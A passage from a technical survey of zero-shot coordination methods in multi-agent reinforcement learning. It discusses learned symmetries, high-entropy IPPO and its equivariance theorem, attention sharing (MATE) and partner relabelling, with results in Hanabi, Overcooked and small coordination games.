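In each of the three-lever game's two rounds, each agent pulls one of three levers. The agents see each other's first choice before the second round. The best rule that doesn't depend on labels is Crawford and Haller's rule for three actions, under which the agents match with probability 1/3 in the first round and always match in the second.

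Muglich and colleagues give the expected return of this rule as 4/3, which is correct if a match earns 1 and a mismatch 0. Their formula for the game uses these rewards, but the description beside it gives +1 and −1, which would make the expected return 2/3.

Five parties each trained 20 self-play policies and searched the 1,296 ways of relabelling both agents' actions and observations. Each party found exactly the six environment symmetries, the 3! reorderings of the levers. These are the game's only expected return symmetries, so the method recovered the whole group. However, the researchers had fixed the number of relabellings to keep at six, so the test did not show whether the method could determine that number.

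Off-belief learning also fails in this game. It trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had produced them. In the version of the lever game where the agents act in turn, the second agent assumes that the first has pulled a hidden lever at random. Every lever then has the same chance of matching, so the agent learns to choose at random, even after a match in the first round. The next level of training starts from this random policy and produces it again. Random players would average only 2/3 of a match over the two rounds, half as many as agents that use the precedent. Off-belief learning works well when actions reveal facts about the world, as hints do in Hanabi, but in the lever game a past action is useful only as a precedent.

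In the cat-and-dog game, five parties each trained ten self-play policies and kept three relabellings. Muglich and colleagues report that their agents avoided the incompatible light codes, although other-play with environment symmetries would have been the same as self-play. They also state that cognitive hierarchies always end with Alice bailing out, because they prepare her for a random or less advanced partner. Whether she always bails out may depend on how a method builds its levels. A Bob who learns against a random Alice sometimes sees the animal and can learn to guess correctly when he does. An Alice who then responds to that Bob would earn 5.5 by removing the barrier.

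### Results in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained three groups of five agents with IPPO. One group used self-play, another used other-play with all 120 colour symmetries, and the third used other-play with learned relabellings. Each agent in the third group learned 11 relabellings from a pool of six policies, and the agents shared neither policies nor relabellings. For every agent in all three groups, the researchers trained three final policies and used the one with the highest return.

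| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The mean cross-play score was 13 points higher with the learned relabellings than with the known symmetries, and the self-play score was barely lower. With only five agents in each group, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Applying the symmetriser to the trained agents raised each group's median by less than 2 points.

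The known symmetries are a weak baseline in this experiment. The SAD agents of 2020 averaged 15.32 points with the same 120 symmetries. Adding the auxiliary task raised their average to 22.07, slightly more than the IPPO agents scored with learned relabellings. Off-belief learning had already passed 23 points in cross-play, and Forkel and colleagues later passed 24 with plain IPPO by changing its entropy coefficient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned relabellings can improve IPPO, but not that they are the best way to improve it.

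Muglich and colleagues describe their method as the first symmetry-based one, to their knowledge, to improve zero-shot coordination without privileged information about the task. QED and ASTOP had already done this in small games. The new result is that the approach works in a game as large as Hanabi.

"Expected Return Symmetries" also tests whether the learned relabellings turn good policies into other good policies. The definition guarantees this only for the best self-play policies, and other-play may produce a different kind of policy. Five policies trained with the learned relabellings had an average other-play value of 23.59, and their relabelled versions averaged 23.34. The loss is small enough for the relabelled policies to be plausible partners.

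It is less clear why the learned relabellings help so much. Muglich and colleagues took the agent with the best cross-play score from each group trained with other-play and compared how these agents played. Both used rank hints to tell the partner to play the fifth card, but the agent trained with learned relabellings did so more consistently. Relabellings that swap actions other than colours might discourage a convention that treats all the colours alike, which colour symmetries cannot do. The learned relabellings are also imperfect, which may help by exposing an agent to partners that play slightly differently from itself. An experiment with partners disturbed at random, to about the same degree, could separate these explanations.

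### Results in OvercookedV2

In the original Overcooked benchmark, two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that separately trained agents often failed there, even when their conventions were compatible, because a partner led them into situations they had never seen. In one kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 when some training episodes started from states that other pairs had reached, although each agent still trained only with its own partner.

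OvercookedV2 requires the cooks to communicate. Each cook sees only a small area, the recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which dish to make. Muglich and colleagues used a layout that extends the cat-and-dog game over many deliveries. The cook who sees the recipe can signal it by an arbitrary convention, such as putting an ingredient on the counter, or press a button that shows it to both cooks for a penalty. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

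Muglich and colleagues used the cross-play version of their method here. Each of five parties trained 12 self-play policies, kept 16 relabellings and used them to train two final policies. The table compares their results with those of Gessler and colleagues in the same layout.

| Study and method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues: self-play (IPPO) | 162 | 6.74 |
| Muglich and colleagues: other-play with learned relabellings | 28 | 15.8 |
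| Gessler and colleagues: self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Gessler and colleagues: other-play with the two ingredients swapped | 122 | 4 |
| Gessler and colleagues: fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

With learned relabellings, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 156 points to 12, but about 94% of this reduction came from worse self-play. The agents scored 135 fewer points with their training partners, or nearly seven correct dishes, and 9 more with unfamiliar partners, less than half a dish. An agent that worked with both would score higher on average with the learned relabellings only if more than about 94% of its partners were unfamiliar.

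Even the 9-point gain is uncertain. The cross-play scores of Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents had a standard deviation of 124 points and averaged 62 points less than those of Muglich and colleagues' self-play agents. Differences between the studies may explain part of this, but five agents are too few to measure a small change when pairs vary so much. Muglich and colleagues report more consistent results, since their self-play agents tended to be either very compatible or very incompatible.

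Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents at several stages of their training, averaged 46 points with unfamiliar partners in Gessler and colleagues' experiment. This is almost three times the score with learned relabellings, although the two studies are not directly comparable. Muglich and colleagues did not test other-play with the known ingredient swap in this layout, so it is unclear whether learning the relabellings was better than specifying that swap by hand.

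The low self-play score suggests that the learned relabellings may have turned good policies into poor ones. An agent trained with poor partners learns to be cautious, like Alice when she bails out with a random Bob. Muglich and colleagues reported the performance of relabelled policies only for Hanabi. In OvercookedV2, they also allowed a more general transformation of the actions than a swap, which could map different actions to the same one.

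### What the search leaves out

Muglich and colleagues search only for relabellings of actions and observations, and their method still fails in the two-stage game with two levers. To turn "repeat" into "switch", a transformation would have to leave the levers alone in the first round and swap them in the second after a match. A relabelling applies the same way throughout an episode, so it cannot do this. The problem does not arise with three levers, because "repeat" is then the only optimal rule after a match.

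The same restriction could matter in larger tasks such as Hanabi, where two conventions may earn the same score but differ in when a player gives a hint or how many hints the partner needs before acting. Swapping actions and changing single observations may not turn one convention into the other. Muglich and colleagues suggest looking for broader classes of symmetry, but these would make the search harder and increase the risk of connecting good policies with poor ones.

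The results also depend heavily on the policies in the pool. If the pool contains only a few conventions, a relabelling may preserve their returns and still ruin other good policies. If the policies explore too little, the search may accept false symmetries, such as the swap between removing the barrier and bailing out. Muglich and colleagues found the search very sensitive to the initial settings of the observation network, which they started close to the identity in Hanabi and OvercookedV2. Two parties with different pools or settings may therefore learn different relabellings. The five Hanabi agents coordinated well, but they all came from the same program, with the same pool size, temperature and number of relabellings.

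## Heavy entropy regularisation in 2025 and 2026: symmetric policies without a list of symmetries

Other-play and the symmetriser both use a set of relabellings, which a designer must supply or a program must learn. Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, reported that ordinary IPPO can work without such a set. They raised one setting, the entropy coefficient, from its usual 0.01 to 0.05. Separately trained agents then played two-player Hanabi about as well with one another as with their training partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, an expanded version written with more co-authors and revised in 2026, adds a theorem that helps explain the result.

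### How an entropy bonus works against conventions

Entropy measures how random a choice is. After a history τ, the entropy of an agent's policy is

H = −Σ π(a | τ) log π(a | τ),

where the sum runs over the available actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many reinforcement learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for entropy so that they keep exploring. With an entropy coefficient α, and leaving out discounting, training moves the policy in the direction

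∇J(π) + α E[∇H(π(· | τ₁)) + ∇H(π(· | τ₂)) + …],

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the histories that come up in play. The first term raises the return, and the second pulls the action probabilities towards equality.

In the left/right game, the reward and the entropy bonus push the agents in opposite directions. Suppose each agent goes left with probability 0.51. Going left then earns 0.04 more than going right, which pushes them further left. The entropy bonus pushes them back with a strength of α × log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04α. If α is below 1, the reward's push is stronger and the agents drift towards one side, as in plain self-play. If α is above 1, the bonus's push is stronger and they return to choosing left and right with equal probability, whichever side they favoured at first.

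### The theorem

Forkel and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations. Their theorem concerns a tabular softmax policy, which stores a separate number θ(a | τ) for each action after each history and chooses actions with probability

π(a | τ) = exp(θ(a | τ)) / Σ exp(θ(b | τ)).

It also assumes an exact gradient flow, in which the policy moves continuously in the direction given above, without sampling noise or finite step sizes. Under these assumptions, every task has a finite threshold for α. When α is above that threshold, the flow converges from every starting policy to the same policy, which is equivariant under all the symmetries of the task.

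The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. If there were no rewards, the entropy bonus would leave only one policy at rest, the one that gives all actions equal probability.
2. Rewards that are small compared with α shift this resting point slightly, but do not create a second one nearby.
3. Rewards are bounded, so if α is large enough the bonus eventually brings every policy into the neighbourhood of the resting point, and from there the policy moves steadily closer to it.
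4. Let F(θ) be the direction in which the flow moves a policy with the numbers θ. A symmetry φ changes neither returns nor entropies, so relabelling the policy simply relabels the direction: F(φ(θ)) = φ(F(θ)).
5. At the resting point θ*, F(θ*) = 0. By step 4, F(φ(θ*)) = φ(0) = 0, so φ(θ*) is a resting point too. As there is only one, φ(θ*) = θ*, which means that the policy is equivariant.

Because of the last two steps, the designer doesn't need to know the symmetries. In the left/right game with a low α, one resting point favours left and another favours right, and the swap exchanges them. Once only one resting point remains, every symmetry must map it to itself, including those the designer has never noticed.

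An earlier version of the theorem also covered training with noisy gradient estimates and finite steps, provided that the steps shrank at a suitable rate. An erratum withdrew that claim, so the theorem now covers only the exact flow. Noisy steps could cause trouble because the pull of the entropy bonus on an action is proportional to the action's probability. If an unlucky step made one action 500 million times as likely as another, the bonus would still favour the rarer action but would take an extremely long time to restore it.

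The theorem also does not cover neural networks, which share their weights across histories. The threshold in the proof grows with the number of actions and the size of the returns, and for Hanabi it would be far above 0.05. So the theorem shows how entropy can remove conventions, but it does not predict the success in Hanabi, which is an experimental finding.

Having a single resting point also rules out useful conventions. In the three-lever game with two rounds, two agents who choose at random in both rounds are at a resting point for any α, because every lever is then equally likely to match. Above the threshold this is the only resting point, so the agents match half as often as they would with Crawford and Haller's rule, which is also equivariant and which other-play can find.

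### The three-action game

Forkel and Foerster illustrate the threshold with the three-action game described earlier, in which the first two actions are rival conventions worth 2 and the third is a safe option worth 1. They compare coefficients of 1.0 and 1.2, which lie on either side of the threshold. If both agents follow the same policy, the resting points can be calculated from the rewards, and the threshold is about 1.10.

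| Entropy coefficient | First action | Second action | Third action | Return when sampling actions | Return when taking the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1 |

At 1.0 there is a second stable point, with the first two probabilities swapped. Agents from runs that ended at different points score −2 together if they take their most probable actions. At 1.2 the two points have merged, and agents from every run favour the safe third action.

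Heavy regularisation limits the return. At 1.2, the agents still choose the first two actions more than half the time, so they average only 0.69. Forkel and Foerster avoid this by having each agent, after training, always take its most probable action and choose at random only among ties. The third action is the most probable, so the return rises to 1, the highest that any equivariant policy can achieve in this game. The agents need the randomness from regularisation only during training, when it keeps them from settling on a convention.

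The most probable action can be worse than the best symmetric one. Suppose two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. Against a partner that chooses almost at random, each of the first two actions earns about 1 and the third about 0.67. Agents trained with a high entropy coefficient therefore rank the first two equally and above the third. Choosing between those two at random earns 1.5 on average, although both agents could earn 2 by always choosing the third. Forkel and Foerster conclude that high entropy makes agents respect the symmetries of a game but does not ensure that they exploit them.

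Ties are also a problem in practice, because a trained network almost never gives two actions exactly the same probability. An agent that takes the most probable action may therefore turn a tiny accidental preference into a fixed convention. In this last game, two agents with the same network would then earn 3 together, but agents from separate runs would match only half the time.

### Which entropy counts

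The theorem does not hold for the usual maximum-entropy objective, which adds the entropy of every choice in an episode to the return. An agent can then raise the total entropy by steering towards situations with more options, as well as by acting more randomly now.

In a task with no rewards, suppose two agents each choose left or right. If they match, each then presses one of ten buttons, and if they differ, the episode ends. When each agent tosses its own coin to choose a direction and then presses a button at random, the total entropy averages 3.69. When both always go left and still press buttons at random, their first choices have no entropy, but they always reach the buttons and the total is 4.61. Both always going right gives the same total. The objective is therefore higher under either convention than under the coin toss, and raising α widens the gap.

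In the update that Forkel and Foerster use, the bonus for a choice depends only on the entropy of that choice. Standard IPPO programs use this version of the bonus. The buttons give the agents no reason to match, so they choose at random at the start.

### When the safe option depends on a reliable partner

A version of the cat-and-dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* shows that the method can find a cautious solution in one task and miss it in a very similar one. Alice can signal with the light for free, reveal the animal to Bob for a 3-point penalty, or bail out for 1 point. Bob can also bail out for 1 point. They score 10 if they share a code for the light, −10 if their codes are opposite, and a net 7 if Alice reveals the animal and Bob guesses correctly. Swapping the animals is a symmetry of this game, so an equivariant Alice cannot use the light to tell Bob which animal she saw.

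Forkel and Foerster trained agents with a range of entropy coefficients. From 8.1 upwards, Alice's most probable action was to reveal the animal, and separately trained agents earned 7 when paired, but at an extremely high coefficient she preferred to bail out. When they raised the penalty for revealing to 8, revealing would still earn 2 if Bob guessed correctly, compared with 1 for bailing out. Alice nevertheless preferred to bail out at every coefficient high enough to remove the codes.

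The reason is that Alice learns with a Bob who often acts at random. At a coefficient of 8.1, Bob guesses correctly with probability 0.71 when he sees the animal, guesses wrongly with probability 0.06 and otherwise bails out, for an average of 6.7 points. (These and the following values come from applying the softmax formula to the expected rewards.)

| Cost of revealing | Points with a Bob who always guesses correctly | Points with the Bob in training, at 8.1 | Points for bailing out | Coefficients at which revealing beats bailing out |
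|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.7 | 1 | below about 17 |
| 8 | 2 | −1.3 | 1 | below about 4 |

The codes for the light disappear only when the coefficient exceeds about 8.0, which agrees with the experiments. When the penalty for revealing is 3, any coefficient between about 8 and 17 works. When the penalty is 8, no coefficient is both high enough to remove the codes and low enough to make revealing worthwhile. Forkel and Foerster note that other-play and off-belief learning would both find the best symmetric policy in this version.

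Agents can coordinate without treating every situation symmetrically. At coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice already revealed the animal, although Bob would still have guessed a particular animal after seeing the light. This leftover convention did no harm because Alice no longer relied on the light. Forkel and Foerster therefore recommend the lowest coefficient at which the average cross-play score equals the average self-play score. A party can find this coefficient by pairing agents from its own training runs, so two parties can agree on the procedure without sharing a coefficient.

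### Results in Hanabi

In two-player Hanabi, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. The previous best was 24.30, from off-team learning, a 2022 variant of off-belief learning. The improvement is small, but the method is far simpler because it needs neither a model of the partner's beliefs nor a set of symmetries. Each policy took 10 billion steps of play to train, compared with 144 billion for one party's search for expected return symmetries.

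Forkel and colleagues also trained agents for three, four and five players. They used two kinds of recurrent network, an ordinary one and one that processes public information separately from the cards in players' hands. In cross-play, every player came from a different training run.

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Cross-play, ordinary network | Self-play, public-private network | Cross-play, public-private network |
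|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

The best earlier cross-play score for three players was 23.02, and Forkel and Foerster knew of no published scores for four or five. The choice of network changed scores little with two players but by more than two points with five. Networks without memory did much worse in cross-play. Forkel and Foerster suggest that such agents struggle to infer what a partner wants to convey because they see only the latest observation and the partner's last action.

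They tried ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10, chose 0.05, and then trained new agents with it, so the final scores do not simply reflect a lucky set of runs. Agents trained with different coefficients were also compatible if both coefficients were high enough, so two parties would not have to agree on exactly the same value.

Each average comes from only four or five training runs, and at the low coefficient the averages vary widely. A second set of four runs with a coefficient of 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The averages at 0.05 were much steadier, at 24.45 in one set and 24.48 in another. The benefit of the higher coefficient could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 9 points.

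Besides entropy, a setting called λ also mattered. IPPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return the agents can expect, and λ determines how much each update relies on it. At 0 the update relies on the critic almost entirely, and at 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed. A critic that happens to overvalue one colour could lead the agents to treat that colour differently. The table gives cross-play scores for two players.

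| Entropy coefficient | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.04 | 5.58 | 14.36 | 22.78 | 22.59 | 23.14 |
| 0.05 | 20.09 | 7.94 | 16.18 | 24.48 | 24.23 | 14.96 |
| 0.10 | 20.99 | 22.13 | 24.32 | 24.13 | 14.99 | 10.07 |

With an entropy coefficient of 0.05, raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 added 8 points to cross-play, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. The best λ was lower when the coefficient was higher. In the three worst combinations on the right of the table, self-play had fallen to the level of cross-play, so the agents were compatible but played badly.

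These results suggest why researchers overlooked such settings for years. Developers usually tune an algorithm for self-play, and at λ = 0.9, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the self-play score only from 24.18 to 24.47. Anyone looking only at self-play would have had little reason to prefer the higher coefficient.

### Overcooked, Yokai and later tests

The method also worked in the original Overcooked benchmark. Forkel and colleagues trained 16 seeds for each entropy coefficient in a small kitchen called "cramped room". As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores approached self-play scores, both when the agents sampled their actions and when they took the most probable ones, which scored higher. Broader experience may explain part of the improvement. Gessler and colleagues had found that many failures in Overcooked arise when a partner leads an agent into unfamiliar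 situations, and a more random training partner exposes the agent to more situations.

The method failed in Yokai, which Forkel and colleagues tested in the same nine-card version as Ruhdorfer and colleagues. One possible reason is that a good score in Yokai depends on ending the game at the right time, and a partner that often acts at random can ruin a careful plan. Agents trained with such a partner may learn to undervalue careful plans, as Alice does in the cat-and-dog game when the penalty for revealing is 8.

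In Yokai, a moderately higher coefficient can still help when combined with other-play. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, and the higher value improved self-play for all three network types they tried.

Benintendi and colleagues, including two of the people who proved the entropy theorem, tested high-entropy IPPO on three more tasks in October 2026. For each task they tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the best cross-play score, a choice that favours the method.

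The first task was a card game in which two agents had to pick the same card out of five. No entropy coefficient, up to 100,000, raised cross-play above chance. The cards differed only in colour and position, and the agents could not see where their partners were pointing, so an equivariant policy could do no better than guess. Agents that took their most probable action still scored higher in self-play than in cross-play at every coefficient, probably because tiny biases in the networks acted as conventions, as in the game with tied actions.

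In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must reach the same apple on a grid and pick it up together. High-entropy IPPO scored higher than ordinary IPPO in both self-play and cross-play, but its self-play scores remained higher than its cross-play scores at every entropy coefficient.

The third task was a layout of OvercookedV2 in which only one cook can see the recipe.

| Training method | Cross-play score | Standard error |
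|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-play with the two ingredients swapped | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| High-entropy IPPO, best coefficient | 125.3 | 14.4 |

These differences are too small compared with the standard errors to rank the three methods. With another coefficient, the self-play score was 208.6 but the cross-play score was only 120.6. The two scores matched only when the coefficient was high enough to make self-play much worse.

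### Baselines in earlier studies

The Hanabi results also raise doubts about how much symmetry contributed to the success of earlier methods. Muglich and colleagues' 2025 study compared learned relabellings with a plain IPPO baseline that averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues used the same algorithm and software library, JaxMARL, and their agents averaged 15.45 in one set of runs and 22.78 in another, even with the usual entropy coefficient.

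| Study | Training method | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Muglich and colleagues | IPPO | 4.02 |
| Muglich and colleagues | IPPO with other-play, 120 known symmetries | 8.61 |
| Muglich and colleagues | IPPO with other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues | IPPO, coefficient 0.01, first set | 15.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues | IPPO, coefficient 0.01, second set | 22.78 |
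| Forkel and colleagues | IPPO, coefficient 0.05 | 24.45 |

Both sets of plain IPPO agents from the later study did better than the earlier study's agents with all 120 colour symmetries. The second set also did slightly better than the agents with learned relabellings. In 2020, Hu and colleagues also found that an auxiliary task that did not use symmetries raised cross-play scores more than other-play did.

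The comparison is good evidence that 4.02 is not a fixed limit of plain IPPO. A new method that beats such a baseline has improved on one configuration, but might not beat a carefully tuned one. The same problem has appeared in competitive games. According to Forkel and Foerster, Rudolph and colleagues found that generic policy-gradient training with more entropy beat algorithms designed for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

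But this comparison does not show that the symmetry methods had no effect. Within Muglich and colleagues' own study, the learned relabellings improved cross-play by more than 17 points. The comparison also does not show which setting caused the difference between the two baselines. A difference in λ alone could explain it, since Forkel and colleagues' agents scored only 5.58 when λ was 0.5, but the networks and other training details may have differed too. With four or five agents per group, chance may also account for several points.

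It also cannot settle whether learned or known symmetries would improve a well-tuned baseline. Two-player Hanabi is no longer a useful test of this, because high-entropy agents score only 0.03 points less with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners. A fairer test would use a task where a gap remains, such as Yokai, and tune the entropy coefficient and λ equally thoroughly for each method, with and without symmetries.

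## Tasks and partners for which symmetry methods are not enough

Other-play agents coordinate in the lever game because one lever differs from the rest. Some tasks have no such option, even though separate parties could still agree. One is the Card Alignment Game, the five-card game in which Benintendi and colleagues found that high-entropy training failed.

### Five interchangeable cards

Two players see five cards that differ only in colour and position. For seven steps, each player points to a card. Each then privately picks one, and the pair earns 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise.

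Other-play shuffles the colours and positions separately for each agent, so no card stands out. Its agents matched about one time in five, both with their training partners and with strangers. Each agent receives only its own view of the cards and a flag that marks the final step, so the agents learn nothing from each other's pointing during the seven steps.

If the agents could see each other's pointing, they could always succeed. Both players would first point to a card at random. If they pointed to different cards, they would point again, at random among the three cards that neither had chosen. If they matched in either round, they would pick the matched card. Otherwise they would have pointed to four different cards, and both could pick the fifth. This rule treats all colours and positions alike, so other-play could in principle learn it. The baseline results therefore show that agents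 need some signal from their partner in this game, but not that other-play would be unable to use one.

### Sharing attention

Benintendi and colleagues propose Mutual Attention for zero-shot Teaming (MATE). Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid of weights over the image it sees, and the partner receives this map as a signal one step later. MATE trains with other-play, so the program translates the map into the partner's labels.

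An additional loss teaches the agents to use the maps. The program calculates it as follows.

1. An object detector marks the relevant objects, such as the five cards. The program adds up agent i's attention on each object e at step t and scales the totals to sum to 1. The result is pᵢ(e, t).
2. The program finds the object on which the partner j focuses most at each step. An object that the partner will next focus on in δ steps gets the weight η^δ, where η is below 1. These weights, also scaled to sum to 1, form the target qⱼ(e, t).
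3. The loss for an episode of T steps is L = −(1/2T) Σ qⱼ(e, t) log pᵢ(e, t), where the sum runs over both agents, all steps and all objects.

Suppose η is 0.9, as in the card game, and the partner focuses on the second card now and on the fourth from the next step onwards. The cards' weights are 1 and 0.9, or 0.53 and 0.47 when scaled to sum to 1, and the loss is lowest if the agent divides its attention in those proportions. Each agent therefore learns to predict its partner's next focus from the last map it received, and the easiest way for both to predict well is to settle on one card.

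Benintendi and colleagues trained 48 seeds of each method and removed the parts of MATE one at a time.

| Method | Other-play training | Sees partner's attention | Attention loss | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | no | no | no | chance |
| Other-play | yes | no | no | chance |
| MATE without the loss | yes | yes | no | chance |
| MATE without the partner's map | yes | no | yes | chance |
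| MATE without other-play | no | yes | yes | chance |
| MATE | yes | yes | yes | 0.82 |

The fairest comparison is between MATE and the version without the loss, because both receive the partner's map. Access to the map was evidently not enough for the agents to learn to use it. Other-play was also essential, because without it the agents coordinated perfectly in self-play but agreed on a fixed card in each run. MATE scored 0.87 in self-play, so even agents trained together fell short of the perfect score that a simple pointing rule would achieve.

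In the foraging task, where two agents must collect apples together, both agents see the whole grid, so the baselines can at least watch their partner move. IPPO scored 0.36 in self-play and 0.23 in cross-play, while MATE scored 0.46 and 0.45. MATE agents tended to focus on the same apple, whereas other-play agents each focused on their own surroundings and committed to a shared target too late. The experimenters removed parts of MATE only in the card game, so it is unclear how much of the gain in foraging comes from the loss and how much from the extra information.

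The evidence from OvercookedV2 is weaker. MATE averaged 132.2 points in cross-play (standard error 3.0), about 7 points more than the best high-entropy setting. That setting's standard error was twice as large as this lead, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two cooks' views of the kitchen overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, and the overlap was usually small, which left little opportunity to share attention.

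MATE also requires more agreement between the parties than other-play does. Both must build agents that reveal their attention in a compatible form, and both need an object detector during training. If its partner reveals nothing, an agent is in the same position as the baselines. A person's gaze might serve as the signal, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners.

### Partners from other algorithms

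In the formal version of zero-shot coordination, as Wolski and colleagues point out, the parties agree on an algorithm. Outside the laboratory, a partner may come from a developer who made no such agreement. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, proposed measuring how well agents cope with this. Their inter-algorithm cross-play score for an algorithm α is

J_inter(α) = E J(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where πᵢ is an agent trained by α and πⱼ is an agent trained by a different algorithm from a chosen pool. They report that other-play and off-belief learning both do poorly on this measure in Hanabi. By 2026, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* listed it beside ordinary cross-play as a common measure.

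Hanabi competitions in 2018 and 2019 had already included a similar test. The winning score was 20.6 points when programs played with copies of themselves, but 13.2 when they played with a mixture of other entries.

The score depends heavily on the pool. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool consisting mostly of zero-shot coordination methods may favour such methods. They therefore also calculate a score using only partners from three algorithms that were not designed for unfamiliar partners, including independent Q-learning and the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Different pools may explain why other-play did poorly in their tests but had the highest average with other artificial partners in Siu and colleagues' study of eight Hanabi agents.

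The Any-Play training method prepares an agent for many styles of play and needs no list of symmetries. It trains two agents together, a specialiser and an accommodator. At the start of a game, the specialiser receives a random value z, which stands for a style. The accommodator does not see z and must infer the style from the specialiser's actions to respond well.

To make the styles differ, Lucas and Allen adapt a method for single agents called "Diversity Is All You Need". In that method, a second network, the discriminator, tries to work out z from the states s that the agent visits, and the agent earns a bonus of

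log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the style and q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to it. With four equally likely styles, the bonus is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and log 4, or about 1.39, if it is certain of the right answer.

When added to SAD, Any-Play came close to the best methods in self-play and in cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm, and it did better than every other method in the pool when partners were trained with other algorithms. This supports training with varied partners, but Any-Play's bonus only rewards play styles that are easy to tell apart. Those styles may not include the conventions of a particular unfamiliar partner, and a specialiser might earn the bonus through differences that hardly affect coordination.

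### Relabelling partners to create more conventions

A designer who has examples of likely partners can use symmetries to generate more. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) train an agent with a fixed set of partners and apply a random symmetry in each episode. A partner that uses a red hint to mean "discard" will then seem to use blue in one game and green in another. The agent has to work out the current convention during play, whereas other-play teaches it to avoid conventions that depend on colour.

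For two players, the objective is to maximise

E J(φ(π_A), πⱼ),

where π_A is the learning agent, πⱼ is a random partner from the training set and φ is a random symmetry. Relabelling the learning agent has the same effect as applying the inverse relabelling to its partner, because only the relation between their labels matters. It is also more practical. The partner may be a physical robot whose observations the program cannot change, and in a larger team, giving each teammate a different relabelling would disrupt their coordination with one another.

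Hammond and colleagues tested random relabelling in a two-round game with ten equal levers, where the agent earns 1 point each time it pulls the same lever as its partner. Each partner always pulls the same lever, and the agent sees the partner's first choice before the second round. Agents trained with five such partners and were tested with ten, one for each lever. An ordinary agent averaged 1.2 points in training but 0.6 in the test, because it did not respond correctly to the five levers its training partners never pulled. With random relabelling, the agent averaged 1.1 in both, because it matched one time in ten in the first round and then copied its partner.

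Other-play would do worse with these partners, averaging 0.65, because its best policy after a mismatch is to toss a coin between the two levers just pulled. But two separately trained agents that both copy their partners would average only 0.2 with each other, since they would swap levers after a mismatch and miss again. Two other-play agents would average 0.65. Copying works with a partner who keeps to a convention, but not with a partner who is also looking for one.

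In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues used published agents as partners and tested on agents left out of the training set. The table gives average scores with partners of the same kind as those in training.

| Training partners | Ordinary training | With random relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SAD agent | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| 6 SAD agents | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| 11 SAD agents | 14.69 | 16.34 |
| 1 independent Q-learning agent | 11.52 | 11.84 |
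| 6 independent Q-learning agents | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| 10 independent Q-learning agents | 15.34 | 15.95 |

The gains were statistically significant except with a single Q-learning partner. Six SAD partners with relabelling produced a higher average than eleven without it. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and the tests used different sets of partners.

For agents trained with six SAD agents, relabelling those partners also raised the average score with independent Q-learning agents from 15.22 to 16.71, and with other-play agents from 15.69 to 17.72. But it lowered the average with off-belief learning agents from 4.51 to 3.85. Agents trained with relabelled partners gave fewer colour hints, because their partners' reactions to colours had been unpredictable in training. Off-belief agents rely on knowing the colour of about 65% of the cards they play, so they probably received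 too little information.

Relabelling adds only conventions that are symmetric versions of those in the training set. To predict whether it will help, Hammond and colleagues measure how much a pair's cross-play score changes, on average, when one agent is relabelled. The change was large for SAD and Q-learning agents and small for other-play and off-belief agents. As expected, relabelling made no significant difference when the training partners were other-play agents (average 19.27 before, 19.39 after). The method also needs the symmetries in advance, so it shares other-play's main practical weakness.

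### Labels with a shared meaning

People often coordinate using resemblances that a table of rewards would not contain. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu et al., 2022) gives the example of a customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper and waves a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries.

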